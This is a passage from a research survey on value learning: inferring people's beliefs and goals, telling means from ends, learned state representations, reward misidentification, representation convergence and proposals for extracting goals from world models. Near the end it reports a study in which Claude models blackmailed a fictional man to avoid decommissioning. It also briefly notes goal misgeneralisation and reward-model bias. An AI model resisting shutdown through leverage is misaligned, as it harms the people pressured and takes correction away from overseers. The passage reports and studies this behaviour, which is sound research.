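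This study measured whether people like being asked fewer questions, not whether the method finds out what they want. The scenarios told participants what to want and what to believe about the robot's surroundings. In one, they wanted dark-roast coffee from the only shelf they thought the robot could reach. When participants answered the robots' questions themselves, they gave the expected answer only 68 percent of the time, and almost everyone got one question about coffee beans wrong. The researchers interpret these errors as a sign that people's assumptions differ from the robot's. The errors may also be a problem for the method, which assumes every answer is correct and never returns to a question.

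### Having a language model write the task model

In the studies so far, researchers wrote out the possible beliefs by hand. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, use a language model for most of this work. It reads a description of a situation and writes a small program that specifies the objects, the actions and their effects, and the beliefs and desires the person might have. The same model then reads the video frames square by square to identify what the person did, and a separate program does the Bayesian inference.

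One test uses an earlier experiment about a student looking for lunch on a campus where food trucks may change places. The student can't see every truck from the start. If the student walks past one truck to look behind a building, they probably hoped to find a truck there that they like better, so a single walk is evidence about both what the student believes and what they want. In another test, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages, and the observer judges how much the astronaut values each package and dislikes each terrain. The table gives the correlations with people's average judgments.

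| System | Student's beliefs | Student's desires | Value of packages | Cost of terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Same task model, but the language model does the inference | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The second row shows that the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could not reliably draw the right conclusions even from a good description of the task. Far more capable models have since replaced both it and o3, which date from early 2025, so the gap may now be smaller.

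Another test shows how a rule can change which goals an object serves. Players collect coloured keys to open doors and reach one of four gems. In one game, a player heads for a blue key at the top right. If each key opens only one door, the player probably wants gem B, because someone who wanted another gem could use a closer blue key. If a key can open every door of its colour, this key also gives access to gem A, and people judged the two gems about equally likely. The full system made the same adjustment when the researchers changed the rule in the instructions, but the language models alone still favoured gem B.

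Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let a language model decide which beliefs and goals to consider in the first place. Their system reads a story and a question about what a character thinks or wants. It starts with the smallest set of mental variables that could yield an answer. If the result is too uncertain, it adds another variable, such as the character's goal or what they have observed, or takes earlier events into account. It chooses among models $M$ by the score

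$$U(M,q) = -H\left(P(q \mid X)\right) - \alpha\,|M|,$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer $q$ given the observed events $X$, $|M|$ is the number of mental variables, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The first model includes what she saw and believes but not what she does, and gives a 50 percent probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. Adding her action and her goal shows that she does think so, because someone who wanted a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses she knew to be damaged. Over five sets of such questions, the system answered 81 percent correctly. GPT-4o, the language model it used, answered 63 percent correctly by itself, and a version of the system for which the researchers chose the mental variables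 answered 83 percent correctly.

However, the score favours models that produce confident inferences, and a model can produce them because it leaves something out. The standard learner in the notch mazes assigned high probability to the wrong answer because it had no variable for what the walker knew. A system that starts with a small model and stops when its inferences are certain enough could make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues report a similar failure, in which their system does not detect that a mental variable is relevant and stops at an inadequate model.

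### Using an inferred belief to help

Inferring a person's belief is only useful if the assistant uses it to decide what to do. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, describe a programmer who sees an error message about a missing Python module and asks an assistant to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment that can't find it. The programmer wants the reinstallation only as a means to a working program and wrongly expects it to fix the error, so an assistant that just follows the request will leave the error in place.

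Ruan and colleagues built 390 cases like this from existing material on software, education, cultural knowledge and personal preferences, and used a language model to generate the users' mistaken beliefs. They gave each case to six AI models in two ways. In one, they just asked the model to help. In the other, they told it to infer the user's belief and background first and use these in its solution.

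The explicit instruction raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions from 24 to 37 out of 100. Asking for ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead raised it only to 26, so the improvement didn't come just from thinking for longer. The score rose to 68 when the model had ten turns of earlier conversation to learn from. Supplying beliefs taken from other users' cases lowered the average score of every model tested this way. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with the instruction on the cases about personal preferences. The tests left out the strongest models available by then, such as GPT-6 Astra.

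The researchers also examined records of real coding sessions, because invented cases can't show how common the problem is. They judged about 47 percent of users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. The AI agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19 percent of those cases. They mostly followed the instruction literally or just asked for clarification.

A robot that corrected every mistake a person made would be tiresome. *MindHelper* (2026) tests household robots on when to step in as well as what to do. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot says nothing while his mistake doesn't matter, but fetches the apple from the refrigerator once the mistake keeps him from finding it.

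### Who decides what the person can be wrong about

The researchers in these experiments chose, directly or indirectly, what a person's model could contain. Ho's participants could overlook obstacles that the researchers had drawn, and Rane's learner started with the information that notches were what people might miss. Tulli's tourist and assistant disagreed about how to get from place to place but had the same list of places.

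Language models make this work faster, but it still depends on parts of the representation being specified in advance. Ying and colleagues had to add the permitted actions and the size of the grid to their instructions, and Zhang's system picks its mental variables from a fixed list. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model to predict what a person would do under each goal in a given set, then compares the predictions with what the person did. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) starts from a list of all the places where an object could be.

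Joint inference can therefore discover that someone has overlooked a notch, but only if the learner's own states distinguish notches from walls. A learner that recorded every square of a block as "blue" would see some walkers pass through blocks and others go round them, and none of its hypotheses would explain the difference. The person who lights incense for ghosts is a harder case because that person's model contains something the learner's lacks, and none of these experiments includes anyone like that.

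## Experiments on learning the representation from data and from people

A system could also learn its states instead of starting from a list written by researchers. It might learn them by predicting its observations, by working back from a goal, or by asking people what matters. These methods preserve different distinctions, so the choice of method affects whether someone could use the learned states to express a subgoal or a limit on how to pursue a goal.

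### Learning states by prediction

Prediction needs no information about what people want. A neural network compresses each observation into a short code, and training adjusts the network until it can use the code to predict later observations or reconstruct the original observation. The code keeps the information that reduces the total error most.

Suppose a camera in the shopper's kitchen takes pictures of 10,000 pixels, of which a television fills 2,000 and the tin of cocoa fills 20. If errors in all pixels count equally, leaving out what is on the television adds about a hundred times as much error as leaving out the tin, so a code with room for only one of them will record the television. This changes if the network has to predict the kitchen two hours ahead, because the television will be showing something else by then, but the tin still helps to predict whether there will be a cake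 on the table. Long-range prediction therefore tends to preserve means, since they affect what happens later, but it also preserves many things that affect the future and that nobody cares about.

The AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner doubts that a system trained only to predict will settle on the right level of detail. In Steiner's view, human values appear only within a narrow range of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics. A system scored only on its predictions will move towards finer detail as its resources grow. Adding text written by people wouldn't solve this, because a system that divides up the world differently would apply their words to new cases in ways people wouldn't.

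One reader objected that people care about biology, since they want healthy bodies, and that a finer model should make it easier to say what health is. The reader added that people can learn the values of foreigners even though brains encode concepts in different ways. Steiner replied that the level of description matters once circumstances change. Today, wanting to be healthy and wanting every organ to be in a certain state lead to much the same choices. If artificial organs became available, someone who wanted to be healthy might accept them, but someone who wanted to keep their organs in that state would not. A system that stored only the detailed description would therefore treat the state of the organs as an end, when it is a means to health.

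Recent evidence supports only part of Steiner's argument. The walking robot that Huang and colleagues studied in 2026 kept less information about its joints when it planned with longer skills. The level of detail in a learned world model therefore depends on what its designers train it to predict and how much it can store, and does not have to keep getting finer. But nothing in that training selected the level of detail at which a person would want something from the robot.

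In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) more directly tested a representation learned without human input. They represented each movement of a simulated robot arm as 2,037 numbers. The simulated users cared about four features: the arm's height above a table, whether it held objects upright, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. One network learned to compress and reconstruct the movements, and the researchers then tried to learn users' rewards from its compressed representation. In a small grid world, this worked about as well as most of the alternatives. With the arm, it did much worse. The network was small and didn't have to predict the future, so the result may not apply to large modern world models. But it shows that a representation can serve its training objective and still be a poor basis for learning what people want.

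Someone would also have to pick out the right concept within a good code. *Communicating concepts in value learning* considers using a few examples to do this, and notes that the code may lack features that would make the concept easy to specify. A commenter imagined showing an AI millions of good burritos and millions of bad ones, then asking it for another good one. A burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside would resemble the good examples more than the bad ones, since none of the examples contains such a robot. The essay's author replied that a million scans of burritos might not teach a system about safety, but that the system would be more trustworthy if it had also seen what happens to people who eat them. The essay also suggests storing the examples and applying them again whenever the system's representation changes.

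### Letting a goal define the states

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, start with a goal and derive the states from it. They call a sequence of observations and actions an *experience*. A goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, and two distributions belong to the same *telic state* if they are equally good according to the goal. (The name comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose.) If $\Delta(H)$ is the set of all such distributions and $\sim_g$ means "equally good for goal $g$", the telic states are the groups

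$$S_g = \Delta(H)/\sim_g.$$

Suppose the shopper cares only about the probability of having a cake on Saturday, which is 0.90 if they bake and 0.86 if they order one. Someone who can't notice differences smaller than 0.05 would put both plans in the same telic state. (A third plan with a probability of 0.82 would match ordering but not baking, so a tolerance like this needs an extra rule to produce clean groups.)

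Goals rank whole experiences, so they can cover how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) describe someone planning a walk to a park. If only arrival matters, all the routes form one telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, that state splits into routes that pass the café and routes that don't. Limits on means are therefore easy to express, as long as the goal already includes them.

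*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) adds an algorithm for agents that can change their behaviour only a little at a time. The algorithm takes a goal, a default policy and a limit $\delta$ on the size of each change. If a telic state is out of reach, the algorithm finds the distribution in that state that is closest to the default behaviour. It then moves from the default towards that distribution until it reaches the limit, and creates a new telic state there. It returns a revised goal that ranks the new state between the default and the original target.

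In the test task, an agent starts at 0 on a line and takes 30 random steps, each with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its goal is to finish between 1 and 3 and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1. Under the default policy, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, each outcome has a probability of about 14 percent. The target state contains the policies that make the wanted region more probable than the unwanted one by at least 0.1. According to the researchers, moving the wanted region half a unit to the right puts this state beyond a limit of one bit per step. The algorithm then adds an intermediate state around a policy with $\mu = 1.37$ and $\sigma = 1.15$.

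These numbers don't fit the formulas for the task. Thirty steps with a mean of 1.37 would take the agent to about 41, far past the region it wants. A policy with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.7$ raises the probability of the wanted region by 0.11 and uses only 0.15 bits per step, so the agent doesn't need an intermediate state. The example illustrates the algorithm but is not evidence that it works.

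The algorithm adds a state to the ontology purely because it is on the way to something better, but it also makes this subgoal part of the goal's own ranking. If the original target later became easy to reach or lost its appeal, the agent would still prefer the intermediate state to its default, and so would be treating a means as an end.

The approach is circular for value learning, because the learner needs states to express a person's goal but can't define the states until it knows the goal. Amir, Niv and Langdon avoided this problem in a study of rats by fixing the possible goals in advance. An odour signalled to each rat which of two wells would provide sugar water. One well gave a larger amount or a shorter wait than the other, and the researchers changed these conditions between blocks of trials. They assumed a rat's goal was a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small amounts,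 short minus long waits, and choices of the right well minus choices of the left. They then looked for the weights that gave the rat's own record the highest score.

The real rats had significantly larger weights for amount and waiting time than simulated rats that chose at random. However, the best weights are just the average differences scaled to length 1, so averages of 0.3, 0.4 and 0 give weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The method therefore assumes that rats want whatever happens more often than its opposite. A rat that went right only because the right well gave better rewards would seem to like going right.

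The resulting states also leave out an important means, the odour. The score doesn't count odours, so two histories that differ only in their odours belong to the same telic state. A rat that acted only on its telic state therefore couldn't use the odour to choose a well. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of grouping may discard information an agent needs to act optimally.

### Asking people which behaviours are alike

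People can often say that two behaviours are alike before anybody has worked out what they want. Bobu and colleagues use this to learn features from human judgments. They show a person three robot movements and ask which two are most similar. A network $\phi$ turns each movement into a list of numbers, and training brings the two similar movements $A$ and $P$ closer together while pushing away the odd one out, $N$. With $d$ for the squared distance between two lists, the loss is

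$$\max\left(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\ 0\right).$$

The loss is zero once $N$ is farther from $A$ than $P$ is, by a margin of at least $\alpha$. (The researchers add the same term with $A$ and $P$ swapped.)

With 100 answers from simulated people, the features learned for the robot arm were no more useful than a network with random weights. With 1,000 answers, they led to more accurate rewards than any alternative tested. Features trained on people's preferences between movements were often worse than random ones, probably because they had picked up accidental correlations.

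The researchers also collected 100 similarity judgments from each of ten people. Features learned from these judgments predicted the true features about twice as well as a random network did. They also improved the rewards learned from each person's preferences ($p = 0.025$), by about the same amount for people whose similarity judgments were not used in training ($p = 0.043$). This is promising evidence that the features transfer between people, although the participants had heard beforehand which two features mattered.

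Features like distance from a laptop describe how the robot carries a mug, so a reward built on them can express limits on means but not the reason for those limits. Bobu and colleagues give the example of someone who normally wants coffee kept away from the laptop, but wants a mug with only a shot of espresso placed close to the laptop to leave more room on the table. If the robot's states don't record how full the mug is, the robot has to learn a new reward each time the person's preference changes.

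Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, try to learn how circumstances affect the importance of a feature. A robot should stay away from a hot stove, but its distance from a cold one doesn't matter. They replace each feature with a *calibrated* version that also depends on the rest of the state. A simple version for the stove would be

$$\phi' = 1 - h(1-\phi),$$

where $\phi$ is the distance and $h$ the heat, both scaled from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.2, the calibrated value is 1 when the stove is off, 0.6 at half heat and 0.2 at full heat.

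The robot learns to calibrate a feature by asking in which of two situations it respects that feature better. In simulation, it asked 100 of these questions to calibrate one feature, or 300 for three. It then needed a tenth as many ordinary preference questions as the alternatives to learn new rewards equally well. In a study with 12 people, participants' ratings of the learned features improved significantly between 25 and 50 answers but levelled off by 100. Six participants had broadly the same preference about how close a robot with a sharp utensil should come to a person, but the other six had five different preferences between them, so features learned from one group may not suit everyone.

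A calibrated feature comes close to an instrumental preference, since the preference for distance should disappear when the stove is cold. In simulation, though, the robot did not fully learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. It also learns only a pattern in people's answers, not that heat damages its gripper. If someone fitted a heatproof gripper, the robot would still keep its distance until people answered new questions.

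### Letting a language model choose what matters

A language model can supply some of this information more cheaply. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, consider a robot that takes a curved path while handing someone a mug. The person who demonstrated the path may have wanted to avoid a laptop, to stay close to the person, or to do both. If they also say "stay away from the laptop", a language model can mark which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state are relevant. Training then penalises the reward function $r$ for responding to the others:

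$$\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\left|r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\right|.$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if the model marks number $j$ as relevant and 0 otherwise, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to that number.

On average, this method needed 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that only gave the instruction to the reward network, and it generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. Deleting the unmarked numbers was less reliable, because the language model sometimes failed to mark one that mattered, and the reward network then could not recover it.

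For instructions like "stay away", a language model first had to compare the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person meant. It succeeded 76 percent of the time. This added step raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53 to 71 percent, though the model found slightly fewer of the relevant numbers, 88 percent compared with 91 percent before. On a real robot arm, movements chosen with the learned rewards fell short of the best available ones by 45 percent less than the simpler method's movements did. When the researchers supplied perfect marks, the shortfall was 59 percent smaller than the simpler method's.

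*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) had used language in a similar way to train policies by imitation, without learning a reward. GPT-4 chose the relevant objects and colours from a list of 29 objects and 81 colours, and the system blanked out the rest of the image. In a study with 18 people, checking the model's choices took significantly less time than making them by hand, and the resulting policies performed about as well as those based on handmade choices after 10 to 50 demonstrations. A real robot learned to fetch fruit and throw away drinks containers from a single demonstration of each task, and could do both with new objects.

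Both systems can represent a limit on means if the instruction mentions it. If someone asks Peng's robot to sweep up a block without touching a pan, the representation keeps the pan. Unstated limits are more likely to be lost. Hwang's method trains a reward for avoiding the laptop to ignore the table and the person. A robot fetching an orange would see only the orange, so it couldn't avoid a vase in its path. People usually expect others to respect many such limits without being told, as Wentworth and Lorell argued with their restaurant example. Peng and colleagues also tested a version that kept the full image alongside the reduced one, which at least leaves the vase visible.

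### Rewards that follow the wrong feature

Even with good features, a learner may base its reward on a feature that only correlates with what people want. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, errors in people's stated preferences and an incomplete view of the state can all make this worse. Agents trained on the resulting rewards tended to end up in situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and links it to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

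The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the agent learns to go there and usually ignores a coin placed elsewhere. It has learned to treat running right as an end, when it was only a means of reaching the coin. More varied training can prevent this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them in any part of it.

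Reward models for training chatbots have similar problems with the length of answers. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models gave lower scores to long answers to mathematical questions. A model that separated the causes of quality from other features was much less sensitive to length, and also less sensitive to flattering phrases that the researchers added to both good and bad answers.

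But length is sometimes relevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that length correlates with reward partly because a more detailed answer can be more helpful. Length is partly a means to being informative, so a reward model that ignored it completely could lose some of what people value. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can shift the pressure of training onto others, such as reward models' tendency to mistake confident wording for quality.

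### Concepts that come apart

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong describes what a learner might do when a correlation like this breaks. He calls the break *model splintering*, and extending a goal across it *concept extrapolation*. In his main example, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad", with each label also written across its picture. It then sees a smiling face with "sad" written on it. A classifier of faces and a classifier of words fit the training data equally well, so the AI should construct both and ask a person which one they meant.

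Unlabelled images help the AI decide which alternative features to consider. Suppose every training image shows either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also separate the two kinds of image perfectly. If the AI later sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it can learn that the top and bottom digits vary separately. Images that combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another would suggest treating the halves as features instead.

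Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to the game CoinRun. They first trained an agent with the coin always on the right. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in other places, without reward, and constructed two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a picture illustrating each function and chose the one for reaching the coin.

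| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Pursues the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

One answer from a person therefore helped a good deal once the agent had narrowed the possibilities to two. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the agent in the last row trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels and the standard agent did not. The algorithm is also proprietary, so others will find it hard to learn why it worked.

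The reader who disagreed with Steiner had proposed a similar system that finds every reasonable way to generalise and asks people about cases where these give different results. Steiner doubted that people could answer reliably about situations far from their experience. If nobody can give a good answer, Armstrong suggests combining the candidates cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms, so that doing very well on one can't easily make up for doing very badly on another.

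Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, pointed out that this fails when the candidates are opposites. For example, a person might want a high bank balance forever, or might want a high balance only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Both preferences fit everything the person has done so far. Armstrong would ignore reversals like this unless something in the person's behaviour suggested them.

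Armstrong also thought that a learner shouldn't need to extrapolate the wish for a high balance separately. It should find out what the person wants the money for, and then treat the right balance as mostly a factual question. This would keep instrumental preferences up to date, as when the shopper stops wanting cocoa once the cake deliveries begin. The CoinRun experiment doesn't test this part of the proposal, because the agent only had to choose between two ends and had no model of why anybody would want the coin.

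## Measurements of large trained models

Armstrong advised finding out what a person wants money for. A large language model can suggest plausible answers, because people often write about what they do and why. The ontology a value learner needs may therefore already exist inside models trained on human text.

This possibility involves three separate claims: that a model can describe people's means and ends, that it represents them internally in a form another system could use, and that it acts on them. There is good evidence for the first. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote better solutions when the researchers told it to infer the user's belief first, so it could work out more about the user than its ordinary answers reflected. A model can therefore have such knowledge and fail to use it.

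### Do different networks learn the same representation?

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *representation* of that input. If all capable networks represented the world in the same way, a concept in one would have a counterpart in the others, and perhaps in people too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

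Their main test compared vision models, which process pictures, with language models, which process the captions. The numbers mean different things in each network, so the test compares neighbours instead. For each of $n$ captioned pictures, it finds the $k$ most similar pictures according to the vision model, $N_k^A(i)$, and the $k$ most similar captions according to the language model, $N_k^B(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

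$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 2 and one of the pictures shows a tin of cocoa. The vision model's nearest pictures show a tin of coffee and a tin of paint, which look like the cocoa tin. The language model's nearest captions describe the tin of coffee and a chocolate cake. The models share one neighbour out of two, so this picture scores 0.5.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. More capable language models agreed better with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 meant strong agreement plus noise, or poor agreement.

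### Disputes about the measurements

Some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. On some measures, networks that use more numbers to represent each input look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so a pair of 30-layer networks has 900 chances to match.

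To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer match the pictures, and repeat the comparison many times. They find the score $c$ that unrelated data would exceed only about 5 percent of the time, and rescale the real score $s$ to $(s-c)/(1-c)$, or to zero if $s$ is below $c$. With $c = 0.25$, for example, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centred kernel alignment, compares all the similarities between items in one network with those in the other. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but find little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement.

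Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself can remove a trend, because the chance level of the highest score also depends on the representations being compared. For one family of language models, the correction reversed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of taking the highest score, the trend kept its direction after correction. They therefore regard convergence of the overall arrangement as an open question.

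Agreement on exact distances seems to be weaker than agreement on neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest networks of links that connect all the items, and found that more capable models shared more of these links. But when linked items also had to be about equally far apart in both models, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the result for links mostly repeats the neighbour test.

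*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) tested how agreement between models changes with the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, a tin of coffee may be the nearest neighbour of a tin of cocoa only because the collection has nothing closer. With ten neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 in a collection of 1,024 to 0.008 in one of 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so a larger collection doesn't make agreement impossible.

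When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to one percent of the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed about the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in agreement to ten neighbours covering a shorter distance in a larger collection. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. The details may matter for preferences, because a shopper cares whether the tin of cocoa is full or nearly empty, not only whether it is cocoa.

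More capable models may not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the more recent ones did not continue the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

### Reading a concept out of a model

A low neighbour score doesn't show that a concept is missing. Suppose a model describes each kitchen by its brightness, from 0 to 100, and by a 1 or 0 for whether it contains cocoa. Brightness will decide nearly all the neighbours, but the second number is enough to identify every kitchen with cocoa. Conversely, two models that record only brightness will agree on every neighbour, even though neither can represent cocoa.

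A more direct test is to fit a translation from one model to another. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map. The combined system was good at captioning pictures and answering questions about them. This is encouraging for Lang and Forré's proposal, although their proposal requires the linear translation to be exact.

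Huh and colleagues also compared models with people, using colour. Earlier research had found that language models trained only on text place colours at distances from one another that closely match human perception. Huh and colleagues reproduced this, and obtained roughly the same arrangement from how often colours appear near each other in photographs. They explain the match by proving that, in an idealised world, a learner trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together will represent the similarity of $a$ and $b$, up to a constant, as

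$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

This measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance. If every observation fully determines the event behind it, pictures and text lead to the same similarities.

Colour is an easy case compared with instrumental preferences. The formula gives the same number for cocoa and cake in either order, so it can record that they are associated but not that one leads to the other. A photograph of someone buying cocoa doesn't show why they are buying it. Language models also learn from word order and can generate an explanation that baking turns cocoa into cake, but the proof doesn't show that different models represent this rule in the same way.

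*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that similar organisation in two models doesn't settle what their representations are about. As with the reporters in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an internal state might represent diamonds or anything that looks like a diamond. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Correlations between models can't solve it, because both models may respond to the same convincing pictures.

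These studies used ordinary pictures and captions, not ones selected to exploit a model's errors, so they don't establish that a concept read out of a model would still track its object on unfamiliar inputs or when a planner searches for whatever scores highest on it. The experiment with larger collections gives a hint about the effect of such a search, since choosing the closest match from more candidates is a mild form of optimisation. Vision and language models chose the same closest match 5.8 percent of the time among 1,024 items, but only 0.1 percent of the time among 15 million. Agreement stayed steady at the level of one percent of the collection, which suggests that the choices may still belong to the right broad category. A planner that invents new situations would test the concept much more severely.

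### Finding a person's goals inside a world model

If a world model predicts people well, it may contain information about what they want. Gillen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Goals in the World Model*, propose extracting a goal from it and giving that goal to a planner. Their design has separate parts:

1. A world model learns to predict observations and is judged only on its predictions.
2. An "Agentometer" searches the world model for processes that behave like agents, and a classifier picks out the operator, the person the system should serve. Together they estimate the operator's policy.
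3. A "Utiliscope" infers a utility function from that policy. The function scores sequences of the world model's latent states.
4. A hard-coded search chooses actions whose predicted results score highly.

The estimate of the operator's policy can draw on everything the world model has learned, including psychology and the behaviour of other people, so it can cover choices the operator has never faced. In Taylor's terms, the design expresses the operator's preferences in the AI's ontology.

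The Utiliscope favours utility functions that are simple and that the operator pursues competently. Let $p(U)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen policy does at least as well as the operator's according to $U$, and let $K(U)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for $U$. In the simplest version,

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{p(U)}.$$

Suppose one random policy in 1,000 gets a cake as reliably as our shopper does, and one in 100 gets cocoa as reliably. Competence then favours the cake goal by a factor of 10. If that goal takes two more bits to write down than the cocoa goal, it loses a factor of 4 and is still 2.5 times as probable. If it takes four more bits, it loses a factor of 16, and the system concludes that the shopper probably wants cocoa for its own sake. (These numbers are invented.)

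Whether the system mistakes the means for the end can therefore depend on how easily the world model's latent states express each. Gillen and colleagues similarly worry that a world model with an ontology very different from ours could lead the Utiliscope to strange utility functions.

Gillen and colleagues expect the formula to treat irrational behaviour as a lack of competence, because adding exceptions to the utility function would make it more complicated. This is plausible for a one-off mistake. But an exception adds the same number of bits however often the person repeats the mistake, and each repetition may make the behaviour harder for a random policy to match, so a habitual mistake could look like a goal. How often this happens depends on how the random policies are chosen and how heavily the formula weights simplicity. They would tune the balance between simplicity and competence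 on simpler agents whose goals are known.

The proposal would also require several things that nobody knew how to do when they wrote it:

- identify the computations inside a neural network that represent a particular person;
- replace that person's policy with another one inside the world model, to see what would have happened;
- distinguish the operator from other things that look like agents, such as chess programs, evolution and even thermometers;
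- decide how long a stretch of the future the utility function should cover;
- approximate the calculation efficiently enough for a large model.

Gillen and colleagues built only a very small example, with short lists of possible policies, goals and environments. They later became more worried that the learned parts of the system would develop goals of their own. One of them also came to doubt that the first very capable systems would have separate parts like these. A commenter asked why the mathematics was necessary, since researchers who could already find agents in a world model could look for the preferences that became active whenever the model represented the operator.

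Interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally, would have to supply many of these tools. But two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update* a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. These decisions make it less likely that the proposal's requirements will be met soon, though they don't show that the proposal is impossible.

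### Teaching a model reasons

A model may represent human ends and still not act on them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studies fictional tests in which a Claude model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model could blackmail a man called Kyle to stop him from decommissioning it. Models that blackmailed him often reasoned that their goal was to serve American interests, that they couldn't do this after being decommissioned, and that they should therefore use Kyle's affair as leverage. In the sample reasoning, the model noted that this could be considered blackmail, but did it anyway.

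The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The assistant avoids the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| The assistant also discusses its ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
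| The assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The examples in the middle three rows closely resembled the tests. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to talk about it, but training on them worked as well as training on about 28 times as much text that resembled the tests.

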